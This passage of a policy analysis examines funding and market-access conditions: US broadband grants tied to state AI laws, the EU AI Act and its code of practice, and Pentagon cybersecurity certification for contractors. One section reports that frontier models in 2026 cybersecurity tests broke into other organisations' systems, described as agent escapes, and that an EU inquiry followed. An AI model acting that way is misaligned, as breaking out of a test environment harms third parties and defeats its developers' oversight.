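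Some legislators backed away from AI bills anyway. Missouri planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion in broadband money on construction, which left $900 million at risk. When Senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by an AI model, colleagues objected that it could cost the state the $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). In Louisiana, lawmakers withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office said the White House opposed the bills.

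Missouri provides unusually direct evidence that a condition affected a decision, because legislators publicly cited the money as their reason. Some may have already disliked the bill and used the money as a convenient argument. The Louisiana evidence is weaker, because a Republican governor's message that a Republican White House opposed the bills might have been enough even with no money at stake. New York was not deterred. Later in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for the largest AI developers.

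Vagueness weakened the EU's conditions for candidate countries but probably helped the White House. The EU wanted governments to pass particular rules, whereas Trump wants states to refrain from passing onerous ones. A legislator who is unsure which laws count as onerous can avoid the risk by passing none. NTIA may therefore have discouraged some laws without publishing a definition or withholding any money.

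The promised money was also uncertain, and a state that expects to receive none has little reason to give up a law for it. States did not know what they could spend the money on, and some people speculated that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to return it to the Treasury, although NTIA said it assumed the money would be spent.

A similar condition on other state laws has gone further. Since the 2025 rewrite, states must agree not to enforce price limits or net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, against providers that take part in BEAD. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026) reports that the condition covers all of a provider's business in the state, not just the subsidised connections. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that a state that accepts the money gives up enforcement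 for 14 years.

California had until 1 November 2026 to decide whether to accept $1.42 billion in BEAD funding. It took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its own rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA was not persuaded (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). The earlier sketch left out this option of taking the money while openly disputing the terms. State governments can do this more easily than most companies because they have permanent legal departments and a constitutional claim of their own.

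### How far a spending condition can go

The US Constitution lets Congress offer states money on terms that it might have no power to impose directly. The Supreme Court set out the limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), when it upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The spending must serve the general welfare, and the conditions must be clear to the states, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require a state to violate the Constitution. The Court added that an offer could put so much pressure on states that it amounts to compulsion.

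In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that Congress had used a funding condition to coerce states. The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and states that refused the expansion risked losing all their existing Medicaid money. Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head". A state could lose over 10 percent of its budget, whereas South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one percent.

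By that measure, the broadband condition is probably not compulsion. Missouri's $900 million is a little under 2 percent of its roughly $50 billion annual budget, and the state would lose it only once. That is a larger share of the budget than South Dakota stood to lose, but much smaller than the share at stake in the Medicaid threat.

The connection between the condition and the money is more doubtful. Drunk young drivers cause road deaths, so a drinking age has an obvious link to highway spending, but it is harder to see how a state's AI liability law affects the laying of cable. Trump's order requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that rely on fast networks, probably to answer this objection. That argument might succeed, because the Court in *Dole* accepted a fairly loose connection and judges have rarely rejected a condition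 on this ground.

The government's case is weaker on clarity and authority. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD, and states spent years planning on the terms it had set. In *NFIB*, Roberts repeated an older warning against surprising states with new conditions after they have accepted a programme. The president and his agencies also cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorised. House Democrats told Roth in March that withholding funds over AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful". The order applies only as far as federal law allows, so NTIA may be able to withhold very little. Congress could fix the authority problem by passing the condition itself, and the clarity problem by applying it only to future grants.

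The savings have an uncertain legal basis. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that NTIA's June notice was a rule that the agency should have submitted to Congress. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) discusses the uncertainty this creates for investors in BEAD projects.

The limits in *Dole* and *NFIB* mainly protect states. A university or company that challenges a grant condition has to rely on other grounds, often the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups fighting AIDS with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the government was using the grant to control what the groups said outside the funded work. NIH's guidelines also apply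 outside the funded work, but they regulate how laboratories contain organisms, so they raise much less of a free speech problem. For the same reason, a grant that required an AI developer to test its models would be easier to defend than one that required it to endorse an official view of AI risk.

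## The European Union's AI Act and entry to its market

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, applies to every company that supplies AI models in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers outside Europe must therefore comply if they want access to a market of about 450 million people. Part of the Act aims to prevent severe harm, such as from AI helping with biological weapons or from humans losing control of an AI system. The rest concerns copyright, documentation and particular uses of AI.

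A developer that refuses this condition loses every customer in the EU's 27 countries, which costs it more than refusing a purchasing clause would. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year and makes $900 million of that year's profit in the EU. The Act's largest fine for a model developer is normally 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million in this case. Leaving the EU would cost the developer $900 million every year, so it has good reason to stay. Whether it then complies in earnest depends on what compliance costs and how likely the European Commission, the EU's executive body, is to find a breach.

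A developer may also enter the EU market without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, downloads and cloud services count as supply, and so does internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that posts a model's weights online has therefore probably entered the market unless it takes steps to block access from the EU.

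### Duties for general-purpose models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the underlying models. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and other groups warned that year that a model with thousands of possible uses did not fit this scheme. Negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT made the gap hard to ignore.

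The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. About 2,900 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Many more companies can therefore reach the EU threshold than the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's AI order.

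The main duties come from two articles of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 53* and RGPD's *Article 55* reproduce.

| Type of model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content |
| Open-source model without systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
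| Model with systemic risk | All four basic duties, plus testing the model (including attacks on it), reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### The code of practice

The Act gives few details on how to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable. Thirteen independent experts set out those details in a code of practice, with comments from nearly a thousand organisations and individuals. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of doing so.

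Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories to the code expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code therefore has a small access condition of its own, since the regulator treats developers that sign it more easily.

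The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, summarise its measures. A developer preparing a release would go through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels it will accept. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days.
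2. It works out how the model could cause large-scale harm. The code names four dangers that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model with up-to-date methods and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess the risk again.
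5. It reports the results to the AI Office. After release it monitors the model, gives independent evaluators free access and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Each developer chooses the level of risk it accepts, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. However, the AI Office can read and challenge their reasoning, whereas a company under the White House accord can keep its auditor's report to itself.

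### Who signed the code

| Position | Developers | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | It supports AI safety but considers the other chapters harmful |
| Declined | Meta | Legal uncertainty, and measures that in its view go well beyond the Act |
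| Have not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | None known |

The entry for the Chinese companies comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki and may be out of date. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The European Commission later listed 28, but eight small organisations have since disappeared from the list and one has joined. Most of the 21 now listed probably have no model above the systemic-risk threshold, in which case the safety chapter places no obligations on them. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how far safety standards have spread.

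xAI's choice is more informative, because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected the ones on documentation and copyright. Outlook Business (2025) reports that xAI deemed those rules harmful, and The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* notes that a company that doesn't sign gives up some legal certainty. xAI had already drafted a safety framework, so the safety chapter probably required less change than telling outsiders about its training data. Meta also had a framework before it declined.

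The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta refused to sign and continued to operate in Europe, which weakens that charge. The charge fits the Act better, because developers must comply with the Act to sell models there.

### Powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on model developers. This mattered in May 2026, when it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although no law required Anthropic to allow it. Trust and technical skill seem to have mattered more for gaining access than the size of the market.

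The European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how inspections work. The Commission may demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing.

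If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* lets it ask the developer to fix it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. Developers otherwise need no permission to enter the EU market, so this is the EU's nearest equivalent to refusing a licence.

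The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to let it evaluate a model, so refusing could cost Anthropic more now than it could have in May.

The Commission may find these powers hard to use. It added 38 people to the AI Office in the summer, according to Financial Express's *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, but they oversee companies from start-ups to OpenAI. Removing a leading model would also hurt the European businesses that rely on it, which makes the Commission's threat to do so less believable, as in the enlargement cases.

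### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It builds on the older idea of the "California effect", the spread of California's strict car standards to other states. In the *de facto* form of the Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules to their business everywhere, and in the *de jure* form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as the usual example of both. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

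Bradford wrote in 2023 that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". A year earlier, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung had forecast both forms of the effect for parts of the AI Act. They expected the *de facto* form mainly among large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Alex Engler was more cautious, according to Crum, because he thought many companies would manage to separate their European operations from the rest.

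Bradford's account has five conditions, and AI models meet them unevenly.

The EU easily meets the condition of market size. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok agrees that Europe's market is as attractive for AI as it was for earlier technologies, but argues that market size now matters less. Many governments want their own models, trained on their own languages, and the US and China use subsidies and export controls to promote their own.

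The EU employs experienced regulators and has had strong legal powers since August. But the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model as well as the British or American testers.

Crum finds the Act mostly procedural and open-ended. It requires developers to assess risks but seldom specifies what level of risk is too high. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so much of its safety chapter was already routine for them.

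**Inelasticity.** A company can't escape EU rules by moving, because the rules depend on where it sells, and its European customers don't move with it. The European Commission applies its rules for general-purpose models wherever the developer is based. Inelasticity holds for sales, but less well for training and internal testing, which a developer can do anywhere.

The effect depends on non-divisibility, meaning that the product is costly to split into European and non-European versions. Rules that affect training, such as those on copyright, are hard to confine to Europe for the reason given earlier. A safety test also covers every copy of the model, wherever the customer lives. But a developer can send a document to EU authorities without changing what it does elsewhere, and can easily switch a feature off for European users.

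The best sign so far of a *de facto* effect on safety is in how companies treat harmful manipulation. In September 2025, two months after the EU published the code, Google DeepMind added a threshold for this risk to the framework it uses worldwide. The company said the change built on its own research, and it may have planned the change anyway. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, but it later signed the code, which requires signatories to assess that risk. If OpenAI now tests models for it before releasing them anywhere, the code has probably changed OpenAI's practices.

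### Products withheld or altered in Europe

Several companies have shown that AI products can be divisible.

| Product | What happened | Rules at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month after an order from Italy's privacy regulator | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Google opened it to EU users about two months after its release in 180 other countries and territories | Data protection |
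| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | It reached iPhones in the EU about five months after American ones | Competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024 and 2025 | Meta's terms denied individuals and companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; the main dispute was over data protection |

These cases all predate the application of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they show that developers can treat Europe separately, but not that the Act causes them to. Apple and Google came back within months, so their absences look more like delays for legal work than refusals. Meta's exclusion lasted longer. Because anyone can copy published weights, Meta had to enforce the exclusion through its terms of use, which will stop a law-abiding company but few others.

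When ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023, OpenAI had made one change worldwide and limited another to Europe. Users everywhere got a setting to keep their conversations out of training, but only Europeans got a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The setting was easy to extend to everyone. Opening the form to Americans could have brought in many more requests.

Mythos is not clearly another case. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that the code suggests this kind of staged access. But Anthropic restricted Mythos everywhere and gave the risk of cyberattacks as its reason. A developer complying with the code would act this way, but so would a worried developer if there were no code.

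### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, looks much like the EU's rules. It requires large developers to write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state.

| | EU Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | The first three, where over 50 people could die or be seriously hurt or damage could exceed $1 billion |
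| Who sees the framework | The AI Office, in full | The public, with some redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California probably didn't copy SB 53 from the EU, because most of the details differ. The law uses the threshold from Biden's AI order, uses the term "catastrophic" instead of "systemic" risk, and leaves out manipulation. Senator Scott Wiener added the framework duty to the bill in the same week that the EU published the final code. He could have read earlier drafts of the code, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces the law's approach to a report by a group of experts that California's governor had appointed. CERRE's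 *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) similarly places the California and New York laws in the tradition of Biden's policy.

Both sets of rules also draw on the voluntary frameworks that developers had been publishing since 2023. On this evidence, common sources explain most of the resemblance. Some of the influence ran from American companies to Brussels, the reverse of the Brussels effect.

Firms now have a reason to make the two regimes more alike, because it would make compliance more convenient. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 does not accept the EU's code as a substitute. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, which it keeps separate from its voluntary policy. A developer that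 writes one document for several regulators will tend to follow the strictest rule on each point, as long as that costs less than writing two. The EU could then influence what companies do in California even though it had little influence on the law there.

Copying between governments is easier to see inside the United States. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. South Korea's AI law has separate duties for "high-impact" uses, much like the EU's "high-risk" category. Crum expects such selective borrowing to be more common than wholesale adoption of the EU's rules. Regulators who are unsure what works will watch one another and adapt what seems useful, and the EU will borrow too.

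### Delay, simplification and American pressure

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast for American companies mainly on these rules, so that part of their forecast remains untested.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for changing the Act, since both had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The amendments weakened a duty to train staff in the use of AI, but they also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or images of child abuse.

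American pressure may have contributed. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to US companies. Crum reports that this pressure, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider a pause. But according to Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Those duties affect American frontier developers most directly, so the Commission would probably have postponed them if American objections had been the main cause.

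Delays can weaken a market-access condition, whatever their cause. A company that prepared early for the high-risk rules spent money that its slower rivals have not, much like the data centres that prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule. Both the company and its rivals now have a reason to wait until just before the next deadline.

### Models not yet on the market

A market-access condition normally applies when someone tries to enter the market, but frontier models can cause harm before then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two provisions of the Act that exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huijts, a competition lawyer, concludes that incidents in closed tests may fall outside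 the Act altogether.

However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. Under the Commission's broad view of supply, the Act could cover a model that a company uses internally to run a service for Europeans. The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from development, a requirement that would have little effect if the Act did not apply before release.

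Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who went further, saying that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy but a strained reading of the law, because a company isn't a customer of a model that breaks into its systems. The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe at the time.

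The Commission may soon have to defend one of these readings. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. It may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

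Both companies signed the code in full and told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public. If the Commission fines them anyway, other developers may conclude that signing and reporting early brings little benefit. If it drops the matter because the models were still in testing, developers will know that the EU's condition applies only once a model goes on sale. They could then do their riskiest work before a model reaches Europe, or never offer it there.

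## Cybersecurity rules for US defence contractors

The European Commission has had the power to inspect AI models only since August 2026, but the US Defense Department has much longer experience of requiring companies to meet a technical standard and finding out whether they did. Since the end of 2017, contractors that keep certain sensitive information on their own computers have had to follow 110 security requirements. For years the department relied on contractors' own statements that they complied, and auditors who checked found basic failures. These rules protect government information from theft and do not regulate AI models.

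### The clause and its requirements

The access condition is a contract term, clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Department's acquisition regulation (DFARS). It covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government does not want made public, such as engineering drawings. A contractor that holds such information must follow Special Publication 800-171 from the standards agency NIST. Most of its 110 requirements are concrete. For example, staff must log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password, and the firm must lock accounts after repeated failed attempts. *OIG report is critical of information security at academic and research contractors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the clause's other duties, which include reporting cyber incidents within 72 hours, handing over malicious software and helping the department assess the damage.

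Contractors had until 31 December 2017 to implement the standard. However, the Pentagon's guidance that September let them document implementation with a security plan and a list of the gaps they intended to close. A firm could therefore reach the deadline with much of the work undone.

The clause flows down to subcontractors, as GSA's AI clause does. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a contractor must include it in any subcontract that involves the protected information or operationally critical support. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt. If a missile maker sends a protected drawing to a machine shop, which passes it to a firm that hardens the metal, all three must meet the same 110 requirements, although the Pentagon may know of only the missile maker.

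### What auditors found

In 2019 the department's inspector general published the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contracts had expired or the firms did not hold protected information on their own systems, and added one from an earlier audit. One of the resulting ten was included only because it had mishandled a leak of classified information. A second audit, *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), looked at ten universities and research contractors.

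| Failure | 2019 (10 contractors) | 2022 (10 research contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords | 7 for each | 4 |
| Did not fix known vulnerabilities in time | 6 | 3 |
| Did not protect information on removable media | 6 | 5 |
| Lacked physical security controls | 2 | 2 |

The figures from the two audits show that firms could hold contracts for years without meeting simple requirements. The nine contractors from the 2019 sample had 3,374 contracts between them. But the auditors did not choose the 2019 firms at random, and the two audits covered different kinds of contractor, so the figures can't show what share of all contractors fell short or whether security improved between the audits.

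The DoD Inspector General found that contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security before or after awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved protected information. In the earlier decision model, this means the probability of detection was close to zero. A system administrator at one firm said that multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses, even though the firm's contract required it. Another firm set it up during the audit, so it could evidently have complied earlier and probably had not expected anyone to check.

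From 30 November 2020, contractors bidding for new work had to have on file a recent assessment against the standard, usually a self-assessment. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so its score can fall as low as −203. The rule did not apply to existing contracts unless the department extended them. In 2022 the DoD Inspector General urged officials to assess older contracts too, but the head of the Pentagon's contracting policy office objected to the administrative and financial burden.

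### From self-assessment to certification

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address this problem. The programme added few new security requirements but made contractors prove that they met the existing ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes its three levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
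|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 110 plus 24 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. The assessment centre, DIBCAC, also checks the outside assessors, who must pass a Level 2 assessment themselves. GAO does not give the share of contractors that pass the centre's assessments, so the inspector general's small samples remain the clearest official evidence of how far contractors' declarations differed from their practice.

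The programme's first phase began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. The second phase, planned for 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get an outside assessment before they could win a contract. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and all covered contracts were to include the requirements by November 2028. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase and later milestones. Officials then told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from solicitations and, according to Byte Back (2026), from existing contracts. Self-assessments and the underlying DFARS clause still apply.

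### Too few assessors

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, justified the suspension partly by citing a shortage of assessors. She said more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment and there were only about 100 approved assessors (DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*). She must have meant assessment organisations, because GAO counted 92 of these in December 2025, along with 633 certified individual assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment.

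The programme's final rule had given a lower estimate of about 76,000 businesses, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. Even with that number, each lead assessor would have to complete about 260 assessments in three years, or roughly one every three working days. The Pentagon had planned to handle shortages with waivers. GAO warned in March that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies had done what they promised.

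Few firms had qualified by then. Summit 7, which sells compliance services, said in May 2026 that under 1 percent of the roughly 120,000 companies needing Level 2 certification had obtained it (ExecutiveBiz, *Summit 7 Reaches Milestone*, 2026). Summit 7 gains customers if the gap looks large, and its total is much higher than the final rule's 76,000. But its figures imply fewer than 1,200 certified firms, which would be less than 2 percent even of the lower total.

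### What certification costs, and who leaves

According to GAO, the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. It expected a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 to cost about $102,000, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a think tank. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and most of the rest would pay for preparation, documents and staff time.

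The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, put the cost at up to about $593,800 per firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). CSIS explains that the Pentagon's estimate is lower in large part because it excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the grounds that contractors should have met them since 2017. The SBA's figure includes new systems and repairs. Some of the extra cost recurs every year even for a firm that complies, but a firm that must spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to pass has probably been promising security that it did not have.

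Compliance is still costly, particularly for a firm that has never had a defence contract and must pay before it can compete. Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

Evidence that firms have left is thinner. SBA (2026) says the pressures caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving, but doesn't separate the two groups. GAO lists exit by small businesses only as a risk. Without a count, nobody can tell whether the programme was driving out capable suppliers or mainly those that would not protect the information. The Pentagon would lose production capacity either way, but in the second case it would also gain some security.

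Part of the burden came from applying the condition too widely. CSIS reports that large contractors demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not require protected information, in case they needed to share some later. Officials also mark documents inconsistently, so a supplier may have to protect a whole package of files because a few pages are sensitive. According to Lattie, the Pentagon's task force on reforming CMMC concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs.

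### What happened after the suspension

The suspension partly tests whether firms would keep pursuing certification once the Pentagon stopped requiring it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, and that their cybersecurity spending had largely stayed the same. Redspin's respondents may be unusually committed to certification. Even if the result is roughly right, it doesn't show that firms value certification for its own sake, because some may expect the Pentagon to restore the requirement and others may have large customers that still ask for it.

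Contractors had mixed opinions of the suspension. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and just over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

Canada has adopted a similar three-level scheme for its own defence suppliers, with self-assessment at the first level, assessment by an accredited outside assessor at the second and assessment by the defence ministry at the third. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) says Level 2 will start to appear in Canadian contracts in spring 2027. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and Canada may enforce outside assessments before the United States, whose model it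 followed.

### Penalties for false declarations

A contractor that falsely declares compliance risks losing the contract and being sued under the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War. The Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee or other whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers.

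In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant hired by the company told it that the score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it.

In a second, larger case, the department announced a $13 million settlement on 3 November 2026 with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government alleged that for long periods between 2018 and 2024 the companies had no proper security plans, had not implemented all the required controls and had filed inaccurate assessments. The companies paid even though the government did not allege that hackers had stolen anything, according to Legal 500's *DOJ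 Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

Large penalties can make up for rare inspections, but only to a point. If a firm could save $490,000 by pretending to comply and would pay $4.6 million if caught, pretending saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above about 11 percent. The 2019 audit covered fewer than one in a thousand of the contractors in the pool it sampled. Whistleblowers make detection more likely, because a firm's IT staff know whether its score is true. The inspector general also supported five Justice Department investigations of this kind between 2022 and late 2023, National Law Review reports. With outside assessments suspended, the Pentagon depends more heavily on these penalties to deter false self-assessments.

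### Does certification only measure paperwork?

Michael Duffey, the under secretary who announced the suspension with Davies, complained that industry was "drowning in peacetime paperwork" (War Department (2026); this is the administration's name for the Defense Department). The complaint has some basis. DefenseScoop notes that a contractor's main hurdle is often changing its internal processes and responsibilities so that it can prove compliance, rather than adding new security technology. Davies also objected that an assessment describes a firm's security only at one point in time.

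CSIS points out in reply that outside assessors not only read documents but also interview employees and test selected security measures to check that the firm has put them in place. The inspector general's auditors likewise found most of the failures by examining systems, and a review of written policies could easily have missed them. The paperwork is also useful, because a firm that hasn't recorded where its sensitive files are can hardly protect them all.

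This reply answers the charge that certification is only paperwork, but not Davies's objection. A firm can pass an assessment and then let its security slip for most of the three years until the next one, with only its own annual affirmation as a check. CMMC also still uses a 2020 version of the NIST requirements, which NIST replaced in May 2024. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, insists that nothing can substitute for outside verification, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Davies wants something more dynamic than a periodic assessment. Continuous monitoring might catch more, but it would give the government or its assessors much deeper access to private networks.

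### What could an assessor check at an AI developer?

An assessor can answer many questions about a contractor's security by testing its systems. An assessor inspecting an AI developer in a similar way would soon face questions that have no agreed test.

| Requirement | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|
| Require a second proof of identity at login | Try to log in with only a password |
| Disable unused accounts | Compare the list of accounts with the dates of their last use |
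| Protect a model's weights from theft | Check who can copy them, and try to get them out |
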